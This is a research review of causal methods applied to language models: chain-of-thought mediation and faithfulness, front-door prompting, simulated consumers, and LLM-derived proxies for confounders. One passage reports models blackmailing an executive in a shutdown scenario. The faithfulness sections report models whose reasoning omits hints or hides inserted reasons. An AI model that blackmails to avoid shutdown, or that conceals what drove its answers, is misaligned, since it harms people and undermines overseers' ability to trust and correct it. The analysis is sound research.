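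The total effect is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. Adding the hint while keeping the unhinted reasoning raises the probability of B by 0.20 (the NDE). Swapping in the hinted reasoning raises it by 0.35 if the prompt has no hint (the PIE) and by 0.55 if it does (the NIE). The NDE and the PIE add up to 0.55, and the remaining 0.20 of the total effect is the interaction effect.

Zaman and Srivastava ran this kind of experiment in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They split the effect of adding a hint to the prompt and report a natural direct effect (NDE) and what they call a natural indirect effect (NIE). They measure the NIE with the hint absent from the prompt, so this report calls it the pure indirect effect (PIE). Earlier, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) corrupted chains of thought to see whether the answer changed, and Debjit Paul and colleagues (2024) applied mediation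 analysis by altering the reasoning itself.

The experiments covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of multi-step reasoning questions, then two larger models on two of those sets. The hint was either a professor's opinion, a line of metadata containing the answer, or black squares that marked the right option in some worked examples and the suggested option in the new question.

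The reasoning carried part of the professor hint's effect even when it never mentioned the hint. In the three smaller models, every 95% bootstrap interval for the PIE on the hinted answer excluded zero (10,000 resamples). The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two of the question sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Hinted reasoning also worked partly by making the other options less likely.

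The larger models mostly fitted this pattern, except for Qwen-3-32B with the metadata hint, where the PIE was negative on both question sets. Reasoning written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was removed, so any increase in that answer's probability must have come from the direct effect or the interaction.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A popular test of faithfulness also uses hints. Researchers keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and call the reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. By this standard, the smaller models' reasoning was unfaithful in about 80% or more of these cases. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer.

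Their mediation results show that reasoning which omits the hint can still affect the answer. They found the same with a cruder check, replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots. Among the cases labelled unfaithful, this changed the answer in 58 of 95 for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares on ARC-Easy. For Llama-3.3-70B with the metadata hint on OpenbookQA, it changed only 1 of 471, so the text contributed almost nothing to the final choice in that setting.

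A positive PIE is compatible with rationalisation after the fact. A model might choose B because of the hint, write plausible reasons, finish with "so the answer is B", and then copy that conclusion as its answer. Moving this text to a prompt without the hint would raise the probability of B whether or not the reasons affected the answer.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint affects the reasoning that leads to an answer. They took 40 questions on which a professor hint made a reasoning model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its first sentence into an unhinted prompt, then its first two sentences, and so on, generating 100 continuations each time. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually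 rather than jumping at a single sentence. They call this *nudged reasoning*, in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in their hinted runs.

However, every transplanted chain had ended in the hinted answer. A chain that reached B by chance, with no hint, would also tend to make B more common as more of it was transplanted. The rise shows that the text steers later reasoning, but not how much of the steering came from the hint. The change in how often "Wait" appears is better evidence on that point, because it comes from the full set of runs.

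Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance approached 90% at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the other hints, it barely rose as k increased. They see the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting, but a supervisor who reads only one of sixteen chains would miss a mention that appears only in the others.

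The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Its reported accuracy, precision and recall on 100 hand-labelled cases imply that it caught only 5 of 16 real acknowledgements. This error probably affects the unfaithfulness rates more than the argument about the reasoning's importance, because the checks on that importance gave similar results when the researchers kept only chains with no hint-related words.

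Written reasoning that omits a hint may therefore still have affected the answer. But a reader would not have learned about the hint from it, which is what matters if the hint stands for something a supervisor needs to know.

### Inserting reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that nearly always appears. They inserted a passage into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out, then let the model continue. "Plausible" passages gave a mild reason, such as pseudoscientists misusing Einstein's name, while "extreme" passages expressed hatred of humans. They ran each combination of request, model and condition 100 times, for a total of 45,000 generations.

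Afterwards they asked why the item was missing, and a language model judged whether the explanation acknowledged the inserted reason. Its judgments matched those of the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 explanations.

| Model | Item on list: no insertion | Plausible | Extreme | Reason acknowledged: plausible | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
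| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The insertions cut the item's frequency by 56 to 93 percentage points. Because the prompt stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. The insertions didn't test whether the prompt affects the reasoning, so they don't measure how much of any prompt's effect passes through the reasoning. The inserted text was an outright instruction ("NO Einstein"), which may have far more influence than an ordinary step in an argument.

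The low rates of acknowledgement are harder to interpret. The models typically gave a harmless reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields, instead of the inserted one. But the conversations printed in the paper include a system prompt telling the model that its thinking is private and that users cannot see it without permission. A model that did not mention the inserted reason may partly have been following that instruction. Hao and colleagues also report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every run with an insertion. These include runs in which the item was still on the list, and counting those runs would lower the rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

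In a single example, the same kind of text appeared in the user's message instead. DeepSeek-R1 again left the item out, but this time it explained that the user had asked for this. So its failure to explain the omission in the main experiment was not due to a general inability to report why it had left something out.

### Looking inside for the same reasons

Another approach is to test whether a model uses the same internal features when it reasons in writing before answering as when it answers directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer questions from four datasets both directly and after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the answer position in each case, then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

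Removing shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features barely changed it. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. A case with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Some features that affected the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

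The main test is a real intervention, but it removes features from a run that has no text, so it does not intervene on the path from text to answer. A model that picked its answer first and then justified it could use the same features in both runs. The researchers also kept only cases where the two answers agreed, which excludes the questions where reasoning changed the answer.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tests the path through the written reasoning more directly, by patching the hidden states at the reasoning tokens and comparing the effect with that of matched control patches. In some cases, patching the reasoning tokens had hardly more effect than the control patches, although the reasoning looked plausible. Models trained for reasoning tended to rely on these tokens more than larger models without such training.

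### Mediation estimated from observed traces

Some studies estimate mediation by regression, without intervening on anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) treated a model's hidden states during a chain of thought as points along a path. The path's *directness* is the straight-line distance between its endpoints divided by its length. They used directness, rather than the model's answer, as the outcome, and asked whether behaviours in the text, such as switching strategy, account for its link with the problem's difficulty.

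In its simplest form, the method fits two regressions:

```
behaviour  = a × difficulty
directness = c × difficulty + b × behaviour

indirect share = ab / (ab + c)
```

On programming problems, strategy switching had an indirect share of 82% in one model, 145% in another and 28% in a third. The shares for checking results ranged from −32% to 85%.

The indirect part's share of the total can exceed 100% when the direct part has the opposite sign. For example, if the total is 1 and the indirect part is 1.45, the direct part must be −0.45. Harder problems are associated with more strategy switching, which is associated with a more direct path. But among problems with equal switching, the harder ones have less direct paths. The two parts therefore partly cancel, which statisticians call *suppression*. A negative share means that the indirect part and the total have opposite signs. If the parts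 nearly cancel, the total is close to zero and the share can take almost any value, so it is clearer to report the two parts separately.

Even a share of 82% would not establish that switching strategy makes the path more direct. Gjølbye and colleagues measured both on the same traces, and the hidden states produce the text but are also affected by it. The researchers therefore describe their estimates as co-variation and make no causal claim.

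Whether to adjust for answer length depends on the assumed causal graph. Longer paths are mechanically less direct, and harder problems produce longer answers. In the six reasoning models, adjusting for length moved the median correlation between difficulty and directness on programming problems from −0.73 to +0.41. Gjølbye and colleagues call length a confounder, but it also mediates the effect of difficulty, so adjusting for it removes part of that effect, which was the aim here. It is less clear whether to adjust for length when estimating the effect of strategy switching, because long answers leave room for more switches and each switch makes the answer longer.

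Regression estimates are more reliable when the experimenter sets the treatment. Macar and colleagues gave a model the same CVs under different names and asked whether to interview the candidate. Differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black female and White male names. The experimenters set the names but not the sentences, so the link from sentences to decisions could still reflect other features of the reasoning. When the reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time. Regenerating the text from just before that sentence showed that the sentence itself had a minuscule effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

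### Is the reasoning mainly latent?

Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that the important reasoning steps usually happen in hidden states and appear only partly in the text. The paper cites work in which researchers could tell from hidden states whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it out. In other work, steering a few internal features improved accuracy without any chain of thought. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of reasoning, which suggests that extra computation matters more there than the content of the text.

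Wang also compared methods that change the text, methods that change hidden states and methods that only add computation, giving all three the same total compute. On school mathematics, hidden-state methods beat the best alternative by 1.9 percentage points. Corrupting the text while preserving the relevant hidden state did less damage than removing the hidden state while preserving the text. This last comparison is the strongest evidence in the case because it tests the two candidate mediators directly against each other.

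Hidden states and written text can lie on the same causal path. The model computes a hidden state, writes a token, then takes that token as input and computes new hidden states from it. Removing a hidden state can therefore break a path that also runs through the text, and an answer that is readable from the hidden states early on may still depend on what the model writes next. Stored activations also carry information between positions, but only upwards through the layers. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a calculation with more sequential steps than the model has layers needs the text.

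Sampling gives another reason to treat the text as a mediator. If a frozen model gives different answers to the same prompt, the difference must come from the tokens it sampled, apart from numerical noise. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) generated 50 continuations from each step of many chains and found that models that reached a wrong answer were rarely committed to it from the start. Only one of the models tested was trained to produce long reasoning, and it reached its wrong answers gradually more often than suddenly. In visual problems, *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found that reasoning written as text had a stronger causal influence than latent tokens meant to serve the same purpose.

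Wang's results support a narrower conclusion than the title. Text-based methods outperformed extra computation by 2.3 points when a task required a written plan for retrieving documents, but extra computation did better by 3.4 points on harder mathematics problems. Most of the evidence fits a simpler rule, that the text matters more when the model could not have reached the answer without it. If a metadata hint contains the answer, the model needs little reasoning to reach it. Studies that select their cases can hide this pattern. For example, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the sentence after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer, but it excludes every question the model gets right without reasoning, so it cannot measure how often reasoning is unnecessary overall.

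### Text the model would not have written

Editing a chain of thought can create text that the model would never produce, much as patching can create unnatural activations. Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning that preceded the blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had almost no effect. The researchers then had the model itself generate many candidates for the same position and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated blackmail.

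The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon overrode them, so a small effect from such an edit is weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter. An edit can also overstate an idea's effect, as with an inserted command to leave out Einstein. Crossing hints with reasoning has a milder form of the problem, because the model would rarely write exactly the same reasoning without the hint as with it.

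Resampling reduces the problem but adds others. If the experimenter deletes a sentence, the model may express the same idea later, so the deletion appears to have no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerate the text repeatedly and keep only the runs in which the idea never returns. By this measure, statements about self-preservation had almost no influence on blackmail, while sentences planning the blackmail had more. But this method selects runs based on later text, and the selected runs may differ in other ways too.

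The other difficulty is that edits can change the length of the reasoning as well as its content. Replacing a chain of thought with three dots removes its meaning and nearly all of its computation, so either loss could explain a changed answer. Wang recommends pairing each edit with a control that uses the same amount of computation but lacks the relevant content, and adding a condition that only increases computation. Hao and colleagues compared their insertions only with no insertion, but a neutral sentence of the same length would be very unlikely to remove Einstein from the list. The missing control matters more for mathematics and other tasks in which extra tokens can improve the answer.

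## Is anything hidden confounding a prompt and its answer?

The experiments on written reasoning measured a prompt's effect by running the prompt. Some researchers argue that this is not enough, because a hidden variable confounds the prompt and the answer. This claim is mostly mistaken in work on making models answer questions more accurately. In work that uses models to simulate people, a similar claim describes a real problem, though confounding may be the wrong name for it.

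### Front-door prompting

Language models often rely on irrelevant parts of a prompt. Asked whether a reviewer liked a laptop's screen, for example, a model may answer "no" because the same review complains about the battery. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, attribute such errors to patterns in the training text. They represent these patterns by a hidden variable U that affects both the prompt X and the answer A, and they use the chain of thought R as a mediator:

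```
X → R → A
X ← U → A
```

In this graph R meets the front-door conditions, so the front-door formula applies:

```
P(A | do(X)) = Σr P(r | X) Σx' P(A | r, x') P(x')
```

The first factor is how often the prompt leads to the reasoning r. The inner sum is how likely r is to end in answer A, averaged over prompts. Nobody can list every possible chain of thought, so the method estimates both factors by sampling:

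1. Sample 40 chains of thought for the question.
2. Turn each chain into a list of numbers with BERT, a smaller language model, and sort the 40 lists into eight clusters. The researchers first train BERT to place a chain close to the language model's own paraphrase of it.
3. Let the chain nearest the centre of each cluster represent that cluster. The cluster's share of the 40 chains is the estimate of P(r | X).
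4. For each representative, find training questions with wrong reasoning that resembles it. Show the model these questions with both the wrong and the correct reasoning, and have it improve the representative chain and answer, ten times over. The share of the ten that give answer A is the estimate of the inner sum.
5. Multiply the two estimates, add up the products over the eight clusters and choose the answer with the largest total.

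In one of the paper's examples, a merchant can buy jewellery for $5,000, which should rise in value by 2.5%, or electronics for $8,000, which should rise by 1.2%. The jewellery gives the larger profit, $125. Of the 40 chains of thought, 19 ended in $96 and 18 in $125, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Causal Prompting gives $125 a weight of 0.755 and $96 about 0.17.

The printed figures suggest that the clustering made the difference. Every representative kept its original answer in at least eight of its ten revisions, so step 4 changed little. Six of the eight representatives ended in $125, and their clusters held 33 of the 40 chains. If both counts refer to the same 40 chains, at least 15 of those 33 had ended in a different answer, but the method counted them towards $125 because of the cluster they were in. In this case, that error happened to help.

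### Gains and ablations

The main comparison is with *self-consistency*, which samples 40 chains and takes the most common answer. Causal Prompting beat it with all three models on all seven datasets, by between 2.4 and 17.3 percentage points. These are some of the results for LLaMA-3 8B, an open model from Meta, including versions of the method with one part changed. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

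| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (algebra only) | HotpotQA (several documents) | MuSiQue (three or more steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| Causal Prompting | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| Random examples in step 4 | 86.1 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 47.4 |
| Random chains instead of clusters | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
| Plain majority vote in step 5 | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |

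Dropping the weights causes the largest losses in the ablation. Without them, each cluster gets ten votes however few chains it contains, so a line of reasoning that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared 15 times. Zhang and colleagues take these losses as support for the front-door estimate. But self-consistency already weights reasoning by how often it appears, so the ablation shows only that discarding this information is harmful.

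The inner sum averages over prompts, weighted by how common they are, so drawing examples at random follows the formula more closely than picking the most similar ones. But random examples did worse on all four datasets, by almost 10 points on algebra. The most likely explanation is that a model corrects its reasoning better after seeing a similar mistake and its correction.

Causal Prompting generates 120 texts per question and self-consistency only 40, but the extra sampling probably doesn't fully explain Causal Prompting's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using equal amounts of compute, self-consistency levelled off as they raised the number of votes to 100, while Causal Prompting kept improving.

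The method also keeps the majority answer, without adjustment, when the share of the first 40 chains that agree reaches a cut-off. The paper reports each result at whichever cut-off scored best, which favours the method somewhat. For LLaMA-3 on the four datasets in the table, adjusting every question worked best. But on sentiment, inference and fact-checking questions, adjusting every question lowered accuracy significantly. The researchers explain that the wrong and the correct reasoning in the examples usually have opposite labels, which pushes the model to abandon answers that were right. So the examples themselves influence the answer, apart from any average they are supposed to approximate.

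A further ablation could test whether the front-door formula improves accuracy beyond what the examples provide. The experimenter would revise each of the 40 original chains twice, using the most similar examples of wrong and correct reasoning, and take an unweighted majority vote over the 80 answers. This keeps the examples and the second attempt but drops the clusters and the product of two factors. If it also reached 88% on school mathematics and 63% on algebra, the causal part of the method would not be adding any accuracy.

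### Does the graph fit a language model?

Front-door adjustment requires the prompt to affect the answer only through the reasoning, but the mediation experiments found direct effects that bypass it. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which answers don't follow from the written reasoning as a reason to think models are biased. If answers never followed from the reasoning, P(A | r, x') would not depend on r, and the formula would give every prompt the same effect.

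The error can be large. In the earlier example, a professor's hint raised the probability of answer B from 0.10 to 0.85, a true effect of 0.75. Suppose half of all prompts contain the hint, and each kind of prompt always leads to its own kind of reasoning. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the probability of B is 0.65 with hinted reasoning and 0.20 with unhinted reasoning, so the formula gives an effect of only 0.45.

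The paper also describes U as a latent concept or implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written chain. But a model reasons implicitly about a prompt only after receiving it. The arrow should therefore run from X to U, making U a second mediator and creating the direct path that the front-door criterion rules out.

The graph also has no arrow from U to R. One model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a bias from its training could affect either. Zhang and colleagues concede this in an appendix and say that graphs with this arrow are very difficult to handle. They defend leaving it out by arguing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only when deriving the answer. The merchant example doesn't fit that description very well, because the mistake appears in the reasoning text, before the answer. In the incorrect chain, the model calculates both profits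 correctly, then writes that the merchant should choose whichever option will have the higher value.

A more basic objection follows from the definitions, though it is not one of the paper's findings. When a researcher submits a prompt to a frozen model, the answer depends on the prompt, the weights and the random draws used in sampling:

```
A = f(x, weights, random draws)
```

The weights are the same for every prompt, and the random draws don't depend on which prompt the researcher chose, so nothing hidden affects both the prompt and the answer. P(A | X = x) and P(A | do(X = x)) are therefore the same distribution, which self-consistency already estimates. If the model answers $96 in 47.5% of runs on the merchant's question, then submitting that question causes that answer in 47.5% of runs. A method that returns 17% for $96 may produce better answers, but it doesn't estimate the prompt's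 effect any better.

Within a single model, U is constant, so there is nothing to adjust for. Across models trained on different text, U varies and could affect their answers, but it would also affect their reasoning, so the front-door conditions would fail.

The researchers' "bias" is better described as an unwanted effect. A complaint about the battery may be associated with low ratings in the training text for reasons unrelated to the screen. But once a model has learned that association, the complaint does cause the model's wrong answer, so a correct estimate of the prompt's effect would include the complaint's influence. Reducing that influence is a sensible goal, but it means changing the model's behavior rather than measuring it.

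Confounding can return when someone other than the analyst chooses the prompts. In a usage log, skilled users may write clearer prompts and also choose a stronger model. User skill is then a hidden confounder for an analyst who compares prompts in that log.

### The conditional versions

Many questions come with documents to read. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, point out that such documents, which they call E, can influence both the query Q and the chain of thought C. That violates a front-door condition. Their repair is to apply the adjustment separately for each value of E and then average:

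```
P(A | do(q)) = Σe P(e) Σc P(c | q, e) Σq' P(A | c, q', e) P(q' | e)
```

This is a valid formula for their graph, which has no arrow from U to C and no direct path from Q to A. But Zhao and colleagues then say that the query is fixed, treat it as a constant and drop the sum over q'. That sum was the part that dealt with the hidden confounder. Without it, the reasoning averages out:

```
Σe P(e) Σc P(c | q, e) P(A | c, q, e) = Σe P(e) P(A | q, e)
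```

The right-hand side adjusts only for the documents. This is harmless for a frozen model because there was no hidden confounder, but the expression no longer corrects the bias it was introduced to correct.

The procedure also computes something different from the formula. A language model picks the five names or other entities in the documents that matter most to the question and invents a replacement for each. It then writes five altered versions of the documents, each with four of the five replacements. The method samples new chains of reasoning from the altered documents and keeps those that resemble the original reasoning. Where the formula calls for the probability of an answer, the method uses the share of the kept chains whose answer changed.

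So an answer scores highly if it changes when the relevant facts change. This is a reasonable way to find answers that come from the documents rather than from the model's memory. In one of the paper's examples, the question lists an actress's fellow cast members and asks for her middle name. Three of the five sampled chains chose the wrong actress, but the method selected the right name.

On four datasets with LLaMA-3, the average share of exactly correct answers was 36.3% for self-consistency, 37.9% for Causal Prompting and 40.6% for the new method. Choosing the entities at random lowered the new method's score to 38.5%, and choosing the least relevant ones lowered it to 37.2%. These drops support the idea that sensitivity to relevant facts helps, but they are not evidence about confounding.

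*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to choose between the standard and the conditional formula for each question. It also replaces full chains of thought with short sketches to save computation. The conditional formula again treats the query as a constant, and the paper keeps the documents fixed as well, so the formula reduces to P(A | q, e), the ordinary distribution of answers to that question with those documents.

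With GPT-3.5, Li and colleagues' method beat Causal Prompting on HotpotQA by 61.3% to 57.1%, but lost on GSM8K by 81.5% to 84.2%. With LLaMA-3.1 8B, it won on GSM8K by 79.7% to 69.7%. This last result is somewhat suspect, because Li and colleagues report only 30.8% for self-consistency, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 82.4% on the same dataset with the slightly older LLaMA-3 8B. That older baseline is higher than the new method's score. Differences in the prompts or the number of samples could explain the discrepancy, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

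Li and colleagues justify assuming a single hidden confounder by saying that earlier papers assume it, that it keeps the analysis tractable and that models tend to fail at the last step. Neither successor paper adds an arrow from the hidden confounder to the reasoning or a direct path from the prompt to the answer.

### Simulated shoppers

Companies and social scientists also use language models to predict how people would respond to a price, a message or a policy. Here the researcher sets the prompt but wants to know about human behaviour, so the argument about frozen models is no longer enough to rule out confounding.

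Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this with 40 supermarket products. They gave each product 11 prices, from zero to twice its usual price in steps of 20% of the usual price. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played a customer who sees the product in a shop, and they sampled 50 answers for each product at each price. As in most such studies, each prompt mentioned only one price and did not say that it was part of an experiment.

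Before it was asked about purchases, the model had to fill in details that the prompt left open. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also gave higher prices for a competing product and for the customer's last visit, and more days until the expiry date. None of these should have changed, because a shopper in a real experiment remembers the same last price whichever price the researcher shows.

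The researchers then compared the simulated purchases with a survey of about 1,000 Americans, who answered the same kind of question at random prices. Respondents bought less as prices rose, but simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even after they excluded the price of zero.

In ordinary data, a high price often indicates an expensive shop or a better product. Gui and Toubia argue that a model trained on such data may estimate P(Y | D), how often people buy when the price D happens to be high, when the researcher wants P(Y | do(D)), how often they would buy if the researcher set the price. The same prompt can express either question, so if the right answers differ, no model can answer both correctly from that prompt.

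### Specifying more

The usual response to confounding is to adjust for more variables, which in a simulation means adding more detail to the prompt. Describing 500 varied customers for each product, with ages, incomes and other traits, improved the simulated demand curve but did not fix it.

Stating a competitor's price in the prompt caused a new problem, because simulated customers treated that price as a cutoff. When the prompt said that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26, they bought Coca-Cola at any price up to $8.26 and at no price above it. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, or they prefer one brand. Gui and Toubia attribute the cutoff to *focalism*, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions. Mentioning a competitor's price in a prompt changes the simulated decision, whereas adjusting for it in a sales log doesn't change what the shoppers did.

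A panel study by Toubia and other colleagues had repeated the price survey and also measured many personal traits. Gui and Toubia added these traits to the prompt in stages and calculated the average gap between the simulated and the actual share of people who would buy:

| Traits in the prompt | Last trait added | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics only | 0.225 |
| 15 | Reluctance to spend money | 0.097 |
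| 18 | Risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 21 | Numeracy | 0.171 |
| 25 | Environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five broad personality traits | 0.193 |

One trait more than halved the error, but adding more cancelled most of the improvement. The researchers suggest focalism as a possible reason. But they tried only one order, so the results don't separate the effect of the number of traits from the effect of which traits were chosen. Reluctance to spend is obviously relevant to buying things, and environmental attitudes might have increased the error even if they had been added fifteenth.

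Extra detail can also make the question more ambiguous. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has read an article about sugar and then sees a taxed soft drink at $4.99. The question could be about the effect of the price, the article or the sugar content, each with the other two held fixed.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Their preferred remedy is to describe the survey design in the prompt, telling the model that the survey draws the price at random from a given range, and that the customer sees one price and knows nothing about the randomisation. This reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% for every OpenAI model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

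For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, but both errors are large. Guessing 50% for every product and price would give an average error of at most 0.5, so the original simulation did worse than that guess.

Fine-tuning on the human survey helped far more. Gui and Toubia trained on three groups of products and tested on the fourth. The error was 0.134 when neither the training nor the test prompts described the design, and 0.113 when both did. They then added Amazon purchase records, which include only things people bought, to the training data. The error rose to 0.233 without descriptions, but only to 0.120 with them. Describing where each dataset came from apparently helped the model distinguish them.

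The original prompt tells the model that it is a customer, and the revised one tells it that it is an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement could come from the change of role. Testing a third prompt, with the expert role but no mention of random prices, would show how much.

### Confounding or external validity?

Gui and Toubia describe the shifting details as a violation of unconfoundedness. In the simulation itself, though, the price in the prompt comes first and the imagined shop follows from it:

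```
price in prompt → imagined shop, rival price, last price → simulated purchase
price in prompt ────────────────────────────────────────→ simulated purchase
```

On this graph the imagined details are mediators. The researcher chose the price, so comparing prompts correctly measures the price's total effect on the model's answers. But this effect includes changes that a shop's customers would not experience if only the price tag changed. One can therefore see this as a problem of *external validity*, which is whether a result carries over from the study to the setting one cares about.

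The two descriptions suggest different responses. If the problem is confounding, listing more variables should gradually remove it, but the results with added traits show that this doesn't always work. If the problem is external validity, the researcher needs human data from a similar setting to compare with the simulation.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, use simulations much as economists use theoretical models, to explore a question cheaply before studying people. They say that conclusions about people still need confirmation from human data. If no human data exist for the setting of interest, they suggest first checking the simulated people against human data from a related setting. They also favour explicit instructions, such as telling a simulated person to care only about efficiency, because these leave less for the model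 to fill in and make its behaviour easier to check.

Unstated background also affected one of their own experiments. They had 43 models play an employer choosing between two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the wage of the person hired by $1.31 on average. When they added to the prompt that such workers typically ask for $12, the effect was $1.98. The minimum wage also shifted hiring towards experienced workers, and this shift more than tripled with the added information, from about one month of extra experience to three.

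Horton and colleagues compare these results with a field experiment in which employers facing a minimum wage also shifted towards more productive workers. The experiment was in an online labour market, so it supports the direction of the simulated effect but can't show whether $1.31 or $1.98 is closer to the truth for dishwashers.

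## Inferring proxies for a hidden confounder from text

Researchers can also use language models to measure variables in studies of people. If a hospital's tables omit a confounder but the staff's notes contain evidence of it, researchers can use a model to estimate its value for each patient from the notes. Some estimates will be wrong, so they are proxies for the confounder.

*Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) uses the example of stroke patients who receive either a clot-busting drug or a blood thinner. The outcome is the level of D-dimer, a protein in the blood that shows how much of the clot has dissolved. The tables record age, sex, blood pressure and income, but not atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can affect both the choice of drug and the outcome.

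If doctors had labelled even some of the patients, an analyst could estimate the model's error rate and adjust for it. Chen and colleagues assume there are no labels. Privacy rules and costs often prevent labelling, and atrial fibrillation can go undiagnosed for years.

### Two notes and two models

Their method applies proximal inference to guesses from two separate notes:

1. For each patient, choose two notes written before treatment, such as an echocardiogram report and a nursing note.
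2. Ask one language model whether the first note makes atrial fibrillation likely, allowing only "yes" or "no". The answer is the proxy W.
3. Ask a different model the same question about the second note. The answer is the proxy Z.
4. Measure how strongly W and Z are associated, and stop if the association is too weak or too strong.
5. Put both proxies into the proximal formula.

W and Z play the same roles here as message length and the customer's tag did in the routing example. The confounder is assumed to have only two levels, so two yes-or-no proxies are enough if both are informative.

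The last step takes two regressions. Suppose the bridge function is linear in the treatment a, the proxy w and the measured confounders c. The bridge equation then becomes

```
E[Y | a, z, c] = b0 + b1 a + b2 E[W | a, z, c] + b3 c
```

The first regression predicts W from the treatment, Z and the measured confounders. The second regresses the outcome on the treatment, the predicted W and the measured confounders, and b1 is the estimated effect.

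### Four pitfalls

Adjusting for one model's answer as if it were the diagnosis violates the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, just as adjusting for message length did in the routing example.

Text written after treatment causes a different problem. A discharge summary may mention which drug the patient received and whether the clot dissolved, and either detail could influence the model's answer. W might then depend on the treatment and Z on the outcome, which would violate the proximal conditions. Chen and colleagues show that one proxy can come from a note written after treatment if the other comes from an earlier note. The later note would have to supply Z, which is allowed to depend on the treatment, and that note must not reflect the outcome.

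Using a single note for both proxies violates the condition that W and Z be independent given the confounder, because a misleading phrase can make both answers wrong. If the same model also produces both answers, W and Z are identical. The first regression then predicts W perfectly, and the method reduces to adjusting for W.

The remaining pitfall is using the same model on two different notes, although this is valid in theory. A fixed model's answer depends only on the text it reads, so if two notes are independent given the confounders, the model's answers are too, however biased the model is.

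### The simulated results

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on fully synthetic data, in which a few numbers stood in for each text and the true effect was 1.3:

| Models | Texts | Estimate | 95% interval | Contains 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 1.304 | 1.209 to 1.394 | Yes |
| Two | Two | 1.343 | 1.273 to 1.425 | Yes |
| One | Same text for both | 1.430 | 1.405 to 1.495 | No |
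| Two | Same text for both | 1.407 | 1.376 to 1.479 | No |

The bias was at most 0.043 with separate texts and at least 0.107 with a shared text. Each row of the table reports a single interval, so the table doesn't show how often such intervals would contain the true value over many repetitions.

The other test used real notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The researchers used real diagnoses as the hidden confounder and simulated the treatment and outcome, again with an effect of 1.3. The models were Flan-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, both small by current standards.

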